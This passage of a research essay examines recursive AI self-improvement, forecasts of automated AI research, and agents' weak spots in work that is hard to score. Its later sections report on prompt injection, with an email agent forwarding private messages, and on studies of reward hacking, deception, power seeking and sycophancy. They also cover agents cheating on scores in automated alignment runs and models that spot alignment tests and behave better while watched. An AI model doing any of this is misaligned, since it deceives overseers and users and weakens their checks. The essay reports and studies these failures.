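| Fourth | 22.4 | 12 | 7.9 |
| Fifth | 27.6 | 12 | 6.9 |
| All five | 95 | 60 | 46 |

At r = 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into less than eight years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion this way, as capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time. No real system can do that, so the model must fail at some point, and the practical question is how far progress gets before then.

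A value below 1 still allows a large temporary speed-up. Suppose that software used to double every year, that r is 0.7, and that AI suddenly raises research effort tenfold. Software at first improves five times as fast as before, then gradually slows to its old pace. By then, it has made almost eight years' worth of progress in just under four years. Agents' weaknesses could therefore disappear well ahead of the old trend even if the acceleration is temporary.

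### What r might be

Nobody can observe r directly, but researchers can infer it from past growth. If software (S) and research effort (R) both grow at steady rates, R^a × S^(−b) must stay constant, which requires r to equal the growth rate of S divided by the growth rate of R.

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists including two who work at METR, estimate that both rates are about threefold a year. One study they use found that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls by about two thirds every year. The staff of AI companies and the chips available for experiments have also grown about threefold a year. That puts r at about 1, the dividing line.

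The estimate is very uncertain. Other studies they list put software progress at between 2.5-fold a year, for pre-training the largest models, and tenfold a year, for the whole process of building a model. If research effort still grew threefold a year, r would be 0.8 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end. Research effort is uncertain too, because companies do not publish how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and running agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing more than threefold a year and software progress is threefold or less, r is below 1. For other kinds of software, Ege Erdil and colleagues found in 2024 that values above 1 were possible, but *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025)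 describes that evidence as imperfect and mixed.

Past growth is also hard to extrapolate from because training runs were getting larger throughout. Many improvements in algorithms help large models much more than small ones, so progress in software might run out if training runs stopped growing. But Cunningham and colleagues mention that researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have them, and might have found other kinds if chips had been scarce.

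A second calculation in the same paper estimates how much more productive AI research has to become with each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index for the loop to sustain itself. It doesn't assume that research effort rises in proportion to S. With r at 1, research effort has to double for efficiency to double, and a doubling of efficiency adds about four and a half points to the index. The loop therefore sustains itself, without more people or chips, only if a gain of four and a half points is enough to double research effort, or roughly 15% a point.

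The observed gain seems to be lower than 15% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. If AI has since made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as they reported for Claude Mythos Preview, the gain is about 9% a point. The true gain is probably smaller, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and a gain in staff productivity produces a smaller gain in research. At 15% a point, the same 16 points would have made research about nine times as productive.

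However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and later points have almost certainly been worth more than earlier ones. For example, the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger. In a short METR note, also titled *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), two of them call the calibration a first draft and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also say the acceleration could be confined to narrow skills, such as optimizing training code, which would leave many of agents' other weaknesses in place.

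### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up

On 6 November 2026, the day after METR published its estimate for Anthropic, Cotra worked out how much AI must be speeding up the company's researchers. Her calculation assumes that the pace has doubled and that AI is the cause.

AI improves through better algorithms and through more training compute. Cotra assumes that training compute has kept growing at its old rate, so algorithms have to account for the whole acceleration. If algorithms used to supply a share w of all progress, then for the total to double they must now improve

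1 + 1/w

times as fast. That is 2.5 times if w is two thirds and 3 times if w is a half. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because both the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

Cotra also assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally for algorithmic progress, which is then proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. If experiment compute has not sped up, labour has to rise by a factor of four to nine, the square of the gain in algorithms.

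Faster research also uses up easy ideas faster. Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold progress at the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months the necessary speed-up may be about tenfold, equivalent to giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day, though she calls the number very uncertain.

The answer depends heavily on how much weight labour gets. Ryan Greenblatt's version of the calculation, which Redwood Research published in the spring, uses an exponent of 0.55 for labour instead of 0.5. The speed-up needed to double the pace is then 5.3 times. An exponent of 0.7 would lower this to about 4 times and an exponent of 0.3 would raise it to about 21, and Greenblatt considers both exponents somewhat plausible. Anthropic's published figures at the time implied that doubling the pace would take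 a speed-up of around 40 times.

In the same post, Greenblatt guessed that the speed-up at Anthropic was then only about 1.55 times. If that guess and Cotra's figure are both right, the speed-up grew more than sixfold in little over half a year. Growth that fast casts some doubt on one of the two numbers. But if it did happen, it explains why extrapolation gives such dramatic results. Cotra expects, as a reasonable default, that AI will speed researchers up more and more as it improves. She writes that if acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) within a year.

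The same arithmetic shows that the pace of progress rises much less than the labour does. Suppose that algorithms supply two thirds of progress, and that labour and chips matter equally in improving them. Doubling the overall pace then takes about 6 times the labour, and quadrupling it takes about 30 times, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. A naive extrapolation from the first doubling to the second works only if the next models provide this further fivefold increase in labour as readily as the last few provided earlier gains.

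Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption about experiment compute. A company whose researchers suddenly do far more work has a strong incentive to buy more chips for their experiments. If Anthropic did so, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, rather than the 80% that METR guessed. In Greenblatt's formula, raising both labour and experiment compute by a factor of 2.5 makes algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, so the pace could have doubled with far less than a tenfold gain in labour. AI would still have been the reason for buying the chips, but further acceleration would then need ever faster growth in the chip supply, which AI researchers cannot produce by working harder.

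### Chips for experiments

A laboratory can multiply its AI researchers much faster than anyone can build chips for their experiments. If chips and labour matter equally, doubling the workforce while the number of chips stays fixed raises research effort by only 41%. Self-sustaining acceleration then requires r > 2 instead of r > 1. Better software may make AI researchers smarter as well as cheaper to run. That would lower the threshold again, though probably not much below 1 on the figures Cunningham and colleagues cite.

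The outlook is worse if labour cannot replace chips at all. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily it can, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which describes how readily a company shifts from one input to another when their relative price changes. If it is above 1, a growing workforce of AI researchers can keep speeding up research on a fixed number of chips. If it is below 1, the chips eventually limit research effort, and an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Even a fixed team of human researchers could then set one off, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible.

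They fitted two versions of their model and got opposite answers. The first used raw computing power as the input. Computing power became far cheaper relative to salaries over the decade, and companies used far more of it per employee, which implies an elasticity of 2.58. The second used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model. Because those models kept growing, the price of such an experiment rose faster than salaries, yet companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing. The estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero means extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

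Neither version is clearly right, and both use just 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. If the true ratio was different but constant, the results would change little. If it changed over the years, both results could be wrong, particularly the second. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments, broadly defined, and 10% to final training runs.

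People who expect a rapid acceleration have several replies. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists expensive experiments, diminishing returns and the need to retrain each new model from scratch as possible bottlenecks, but argues that none is decisive and that progress could become dramatically faster despite all of them. The world's AI computing capacity is also growing about 3.3-fold a year, and better AI earns money to buy more. This economic feedback is slower than the feedback through software because data centres take about two years to build. Local opposition can slow it further, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

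Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. Outsiders can't check this because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The finding also covers only one year, and a shortage of chips should get worse as the AI workforce grows.

### Whether AI can choose the right experiments

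A shortage of chips matters less to researchers who choose their experiments well. Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) tested this kind of judgement in *TasteVal*, a set of eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designs the experiments, a fixed coding agent runs them, and the model draws the conclusions, so differences in programming skill do not affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. On tasks like these, that is equivalent to having 2.3 times as many chips. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that pace it would increase sixteenfold in a year, far faster than the number of chips is growing.

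Results are much worse when models have to judge research before anyone has done it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for a coin toss. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The labels are opinions, so a model that disagrees with them is not necessarily wrong, but these results show no sign of the rapid improvement that *TasteVal* found.

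The two tests measure different parts of a researcher's job. In *TasteVal* the research question is already chosen, and the model can use each experiment's result to choose the next experiment. In *TASTE* the model must predict which project is worth starting, with no results to go on. A loop that improves AI needs both abilities, though people can supply the second by choosing the projects.

Other evidence is similarly mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for models released in 2025. They also cite a study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly relative to human ones. But another study, of four attempts at fully autonomous research, found weaknesses in both taste and execution. In the NeurIPS experiment that Salvaggio described, agents kept pursuing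 approaches that had plainly failed. AI seems good at producing ideas that look promising and at refining experiments that give clear feedback, but worse at deciding when to abandon a whole line of work.

### Ideas that get harder to find

The growth model's use of b assumes that improvements get harder to find at a steady rate, but the difficulty may rise abruptly instead. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that helps optimize an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Many observers have noticed that agents find the easy improvements. If a robot can reach only the lower branches, the harvest jumps when it arrives and falls back once those branches are bare.

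Some kinds of improvement also have a limit. If the low-level code that runs a model uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, research can at most double the code's speed. And if agents make one part of training much more efficient but cannot improve another, the other part soon accounts for most of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues expect these effects to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can help with whatever is holding it back.

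The obvious reply is that each new model can make discoveries that earlier ones could not. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) also argues that far more discoveries are within reach than people assume. He points out that AI has solved famous mathematical problems without being able to ask deep new questions, mostly through extreme persistence and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. This has limited value in mathematics, where the purpose is to understand, but AI companies care mainly about whether a method works. Patel's example is the transformer, published in 2017. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that people could have invented it two years earlier from existing ideas.

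Patel's comparison leaves out how much computing power it takes to check a result. Checking a proof takes little, so an AI system can try thousands of approaches to a theorem. But testing whether a new training recipe works on a large model requires training a large model. The comparison therefore holds best for improvements that show up in small experiments, and the shortage of chips limits the rest.

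### Losses in the loop

Nathan Lambert accepts that AI already helps to improve AI but thinks that friction will keep the process from taking off. In *Lossy self-improvement*, from his newsletter Interconnects, he predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

He argues that agents can automate only narrow research. They are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test, but a model with a lower error is not always more useful. He says over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance without making the model worse at something else. The best researchers get many ideas to work together, which he thinks is a very different skill. He remembers similar excitement during his PhD about AutoML, a field that tried to automate model design, and says it never changed his job.

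Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, and some people can get value out of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He thinks having AI assign the tasks would only postpone the problem, because copies of the same model tend to propose similar solutions. In the growth model, this means the value of a is small, since doubling the number of agents produces much less than twice the useful effort. Finally, people will not leave it entirely to agents to decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of chips.

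METR's finding that the pace has doubled is consistent with Lambert's view, since he expected 2026 to feel like a huge step. His view implies that the pace will settle at its new level, or below it, once AI has refined the existing way of building models. *TasteVal* counts against him more directly, because it shows models rapidly getting better at choosing experiments as well as running them. But each of its tasks is a single research problem, so it does not test whether a model can combine many improvements in one system, which Lambert considers the hardest part.

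His argument matters most for weaknesses that need a new method to fix. He worries that AI will make the industry much better at small, measurable improvements without producing the new approaches needed for abilities such as continual learning. If he is right, faster research would make agents more consistent and better at long tasks while leaving them unable to learn on the job. Cunningham and colleagues note that a narrow system searching for higher test scores could still happen to discover an algorithm that learns efficiently after release.

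### A system that rewrites its own code

Researchers have built small systems that improve themselves. One is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of that name. It is named partly after the Gödel machine, an older theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The newer system tests its changes instead of requiring a proof.

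The system begins with a simple coding agent. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. That agent examines records of tasks it failed, then proposes and makes a change to its own code. The new version attempts a set of programming problems, and the system adds it to the archive if it still works as a coding agent. Keeping many versions, not just the best one, lets the system return to a mediocre agent whose design later turns out to be useful. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. The changes included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a routine that produces several solutions and picks one.

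This is real feedback, because an agent that is better at programming should also be better at reprogramming itself. But such a system has to level off, because it changes only the scaffold and not the language model inside. A better scaffold can bring out abilities that the model already has and remove obstacles such as clumsy editing tools, but there are only so many of these to remove. The test score is also the only measure of improvement, so nothing pushes the system to develop abilities that the test does not reward, and the score stops distinguishing better versions from worse ones as it approaches 100%.

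To go further, the loop would have to include training the model itself, which takes large numbers of chips and often months of work. In a second survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) find that existing systems can keep useful changes and sometimes improve the way they produce the next ones. They conclude that no study has yet shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates, and name the quality of feedback and the lack of independent testing among the main constraints.

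### Forecasts that depend on compounding

Forecasts of when AI will take over AI research became much earlier after METR's report. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. This means AI so good that a company would choose it with no human researchers over the world's best human team without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. By 10 November, all the forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

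Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo thinks an intelligence explosion will more likely than not produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil puts the chance at about 20%.

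| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed by METR | August 2025 | 20% chance that effective compute will grow three times as fast by 2029 |
| Superforecasters surveyed by METR | August 2025 | 8% chance of the same |
| Thomas Kwa, METR | February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research and development in about 2032 |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | 60% chance of AI that could build its own successor by the end of 2028 |
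| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation in 2040 (median) |

The newest forecasts are less independent than they look. Lifland and colleagues say that METR's report influenced them more than any other source, and Patel also cites it. The AI Futures Project now interprets METR's estimate to mean that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then. If the measurement is sound, forecasters should update a great deal on such a surprise. But if nostalgebraist is right that much of the acceleration came from reinforcement learning, or if Tadepalli is right about experiment compute, much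 of that update was a mistake.

Some of the forecasts for 2027 do not depend on r being above 1. Lifland and colleagues extend the recent improvement in research judgement in a straight line, with no further acceleration, and get July or September 2027, depending on whether they allow for uncertainty in the model's parameters. Extending the speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028. Compounding matters more for what happens afterwards. In a simple model by Tom Davidson, superintelligence arrives in about a year, but only if software progress can feed on itself without more chips. Someone who doubts this could still expect AI to do most AI research by 2028, followed by a burst of progress that fades.

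Erdil forecasts this more gradual kind of progress. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence by then.

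## Work that is hard to score, and whether faster research would help

Faster AI research would remove agents' present weaknesses sooner only if the extra progress extended to those weaknesses. Agents have improved fastest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can score the result. Several of their remaining weaknesses appear mainly in work that nobody can score quickly, so the benefit of faster research depends partly on how much the lack of a quick score slows progress.

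### Why checkable work improves fastest

Developers use scores during reinforcement learning to determine which attempts a model learns from. They also use scores to compare training methods, so they can try hundreds and keep the best. AISI points out that strategic decisions don't provide a usable score for either purpose, because their consequences take a long time to appear and are hard to trace to any one action. Other work depends on taste or intuition, which is hard to grade objectively.

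An unreliable score is usually better than none, but it makes training more expensive. Suppose a grader labels each attempt good or bad and is right with probability q, and its mistakes are random. If one version of a model does good work more often than another, the measured difference between them shrinks by a factor of 2q − 1. When about half of all attempts are good, detecting the difference takes

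1 / (2q − 1)²

times as many graded attempts as it would with a perfect grader. That is about 1.6 times as many if the grader is right 90% of the time, and 25 times as many if it is right 60% of the time, which is how often the best model agreed with experts about research proposals in *TASTE*.

More data will not help if the grader's mistakes are systematic. If a grader tends to prefer long reports, training will produce long reports, and the score will rise whether or not the reports are better.

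The difficulty of scoring some work also limits what people know about agents. *AI's Reliability Gap* argues that researchers have mostly built the tests that are easiest to build, which use isolated tasks with answers a program can check. Such tasks are also the easiest to train on. The tests leave out much of a working day, such as coping with ambiguity, knowing how an organization does things, and coordinating with colleagues.

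But developers can make some hard-to-check work easier to check, for example by writing a detailed checklist or having a second model compare two drafts. Agents have also improved quickly on work that people grade, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. So the difficulty of scoring work slows progress but doesn't stop it, and the size of the slowdown depends on the kind of work.

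### Learning on the job

Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, explains more fully why he could not coach language models in his editorial work. After more than a hundred hours, he rated their work about five out of ten. A new employee might start no better but would improve by noticing what the audience likes and thinking about what went wrong, whereas Patel could only rewrite a model's instructions.

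He compares this to teaching the saxophone by making each student leave after a mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play a piece by Charlie Parker. However good the notes become, nobody will learn the saxophone from them.

Models do adapt within a session. When Patel replaced a bad paragraph with his own version, the model's next suggestions matched his style better, but this improvement didn't carry over to later sessions. Summaries of past work only partly solved the problem. Anthropic's coding agent sometimes undid an improvement that had taken effort to find, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

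Experts disagreed about how hard this would be to fix. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel. Amodei was more optimistic and said in August 2025 that there was some evidence for his view. The usual reply to Patel is that a long context or written notes can take the place of learning.

AI agents performed poorly with long contexts at the start of 2026. *AI's Reliability Gap* cites LOCA-Bench, which gives agents office-style tasks with increasing amounts of material in the context. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in February, completed 96% of tasks when the context held 8,000 tokens and 14.7% when it held 256,000. Stronger models have come out since, so the drop may now be smaller. But a model that can take in a million tokens may not be able to use them well.

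Written notes have done better, at least in one kind of work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five agents search for better ways to train small models. Each agent began every attempt in a fresh session, with a file recording what it had already tried and a forum where it could read the other agents' results. This setup is very similar to Patel's saxophone lesson, yet the agents' results kept improving over roughly 150 attempts. In one test without the forum, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap they were working on, compared with 23.3% with it, although each figure comes from a single run.

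This success doesn't refute Patel, who expected summaries to fail mainly outside software engineering, where experience is harder to put into words. The agents were writing training programs and got a score after each attempt. An editor's sense of when a conversation drags is much harder to write down, and nobody scores it.

The remaining option is to change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a company's own examples. This might well be enough for a narrow job such as tidying one podcast's transcripts, but few products make it easy. Doing it continually is harder, because each customer would need a separate version and training on new material can damage the model's existing skills. AISI regards methods that let a model adjust itself in response to new information as an early sign of progress, especially if they spread from laboratory demonstrations to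 real use.

Wang (2026), in *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?*, makes the more modest claim that an agent can get better at its job without a new model, for example by learning to find useful information, choose the right tool, or check that it has finished. This kind of learning is already practical and would remove some of the repeated mistakes that annoy users, but it would not give an agent the feel for a job that a good employee develops over six months.

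Patel thought there was an even chance that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, just outside the five-year standard for a temporary weakness. He expected developers to release flawed early versions first, so people should see the change coming. By February 2026 his rating of the models' editorial work had risen to about seven out of ten, although they had learned nothing from him. For many users, getting a better model every few months may make up for its inability to learn on the job, but it won't help much when the work depends on knowing what a particular client wants.

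### Code that passes the tests

Even when a task has an automatic check, passing the check may not be enough for the people who use the work. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a fault that someone reported in a real open-source project, then runs tests on the agent's repair. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares those tests with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.)

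METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. They reviewed 296 repairs that five models had written for 95 faults, and 265 of the repairs had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each repair. They accepted each repair or asked for changes, and gave their main reason.

Reviewers can be inconsistent too, so METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written repairs that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its repairs accepted would score 50%.

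After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the agents' repairs that passed the tests. The models scored on average 24 percentage points lower when graded by maintainers than when graded by the tests. Without the adjustment, the maintainers rejected between half and two thirds of the agents' passing repairs, compared with about a third of the repairs written by humans.

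Some of the rejected repairs did not fix the fault, and others broke something else. Many worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. The reasons for rejection changed as models improved. Maintainers accepted hardly more of Claude Opus 4's repairs than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of Opus 4's failures were only about code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. This looks like a delay, with models learning to satisfy the tests first and the reviewers later.

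METR can't tell whether the delay is getting longer. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' scores (standard error 5.5). When METR counted only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), which is no evidence of a trend.

The study also doesn't show that agents can't satisfy a maintainer. Each agent had one try and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the remaining problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR's research notes up to mid-November don't include a repeat with later models. The figure of one half therefore describes agents that are now more than a year old. On the other hand, the human repairs in the sample changed only about 17 lines on average, and larger changes give an agent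 more chances to do something a maintainer dislikes.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that open-source developers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. To check for this, METR had maintainers review 31 repairs that had failed the tests. The maintainers found valid repairs for only one of 27 faults, so on these projects the tests were too lenient much more often than too strict.

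### Agents in messy settings

AISI cites two experiments that used agents outside controlled tests. In Project Vend, Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine, and the business did not make a profit. In the AI Village, teams of agents pursue goals such as raising money for charity. Both experiments revealed surprising weaknesses in systems that did well on ordinary tests.

Anthropic reported in December 2025 that, with newer models and better tools for tracking stock and customers, the shop had largely stopped having money-losing weeks. The company credited much of the improvement to procedures that made the agent check prices and delivery times before promising anything. Staff could still talk the agent into bad deals. Later results from the AI Village are harder to compare with the first ones, because the agents' goal keeps changing.

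*AI's Reliability Gap* describes Human-in-Loop-Bench, which tests whether agents ask for help when they need it. It takes programming and database tasks and removes some of the information an agent needs, or adds a contradiction. The agent can put questions to a simulated user. With complete information, models solved between 75% and 89% of the tasks within three tries. With information missing, they solved between 4% and 24%, and often failed to notice that they needed to ask. By the middle of 2026, the best score with information missing had reached only about 29%.

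Agents did even worse on longer office projects. Claude Fable 5 had a pass rate of 3% on AA-Briefcase, which uses projects designed by experts in fields such as banking and product management. The essay also cites a February study of agents that companies were using, in which 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The low step counts may partly reflect caution, since a company can limit an agent that would have managed on its own.

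These results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the large gains on the Remote Labor Index suggest that the newest agents would do better. But those gains may not fully carry over, because a freelance project with a written brief is more clearly defined than running a shop whose customers haggle.

Developers can turn part of this messy work into tasks a program can score by hiding a fact, simulating the person who knows it, and rewarding the agent for asking. An agent that trains on thousands of such tasks should get better at noticing when something is missing. But a simulation contains only the surprises its designers thought of. A real shop supplies new ones but gives feedback slowly, perhaps one profit figure a week, whereas the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment got about 150 scores within two days.

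### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Agents read web pages, emails and documents that strangers wrote, and some of that text may contain instructions meant for the agent. Engineers call this prompt injection. A model receives the user's request and the stranger's text in the same input, and it can mistake the stranger's instructions for the user's. An agent that manages email might then follow an instruction in an incoming email to forward private messages.

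Training can make this less likely. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the best method closed 79% of the gap between a small model's original resistance to such instructions and perfect resistance. But OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like online scams, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that no browser agent was immune, and that even a 1% success rate for attacks was a meaningful risk.

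A rate of 1% is less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker can try again. If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts and each has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Attackers also learn which attempts come closest, so the average success rate in a test may understate the danger. Most other weaknesses stay fixed once developers fix them, but here faster AI research could also help the attackers. Companies can limit the damage, for example by restricting which accounts an agent can reach or requiring a person to approve payments. These measures make agents safer but don't make the model harder to fool, and they take away some of the independence that makes agents useful.

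### An experiment in automated repair

Chen and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether agents could reduce known faults in other models without much human help. They chose ten alignment failures, which are cases where a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. Several of these, such as making unsupported claims and hiding uncertainty, are also reasons people can't rely on agents.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. It read earlier research, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper on it. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip and received that model's scores. The team could repeat this for up to 48 hours.

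For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model resists 60% of attacks before training and 90% afterwards, the method has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests for each failure using a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

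| Failure | What the model does | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it has represented as false, under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in its material | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Gives harmful help when someone disguises the request | 67% |
| Social bias | Treats people differently by demographic group | 60% |
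| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For each failure, the methods also helped on a test the agents had never seen. They helped on larger models too, and in most of the longer conversations that the researchers used as a further check. Unsupported claims and hidden uncertainty, two of the failures closest to what users complain about in agents, were among those that improved least. This ranking is only rough, because the tests and models differ between failures. Still, it agrees with the Princeton study, in which agents' confidence hardly improved as a guide to which of their answers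 were right.

Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety also proposed methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150. But part of the agents' advantage is real, because they cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, so a company can afford to let them try many more ideas.

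In a smaller study, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. In about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap on an audit of the same ten failures. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%. A weaker model can therefore help improve a stronger one, at least on these ten measured failures, and the self-improvement argument depends on this.

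### Why the result may not extend further

All ten failures were already well known, and researchers had written tests for them. The agents had no part in discovering that deception was a problem or deciding how to measure it. Chen and colleagues conclude only that automating research on "well-characterized failures" may soon be practical. The agents' success was also limited in an earlier experiment, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, because their solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

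Training also may not carry over from the tests to everything else a model does. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside models) at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

These two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Chen and colleagues tested whether a method carried over to another test of the same failure, while Lindsey is concerned with how a model behaves across very different situations. Chen and colleagues also found that improvements carried over only when agents worked on several tests that measured the failure in different ways. How well automated repairs generalize may therefore depend on how broadly people have measured the problem. Chen and colleagues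 did not check whether the repairs would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which commercial models normally go through.

Better scores may also overstate the improvement. In a METR study published in November, agents explored 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because an alignment test looked fake. A model that can recognize such a test may behave better during the test than in real work. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less from reading its written reasoning.

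The agents that do the research can also cheat or produce work that is hard to review. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts they examined. Most of it was resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the methods they reported came from cheating. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, three case studies from Arcadia Impact, describes agents that sometimes cheated blatantly when told to raise a score. Each run also produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon, and researchers who looked through them often got the wrong impression.

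*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that the danger is greatest where nobody can check the work well. Agents could then produce a convincing but false case that a model is safe, even without trying to deceive anyone. A forum post about the paper explains that agents with the same training tend to make related mistakes. Suppose each of ten checks has a 20% chance of missing a fault. The chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million if the checks are independent, but 20% if they share the same blind spot.

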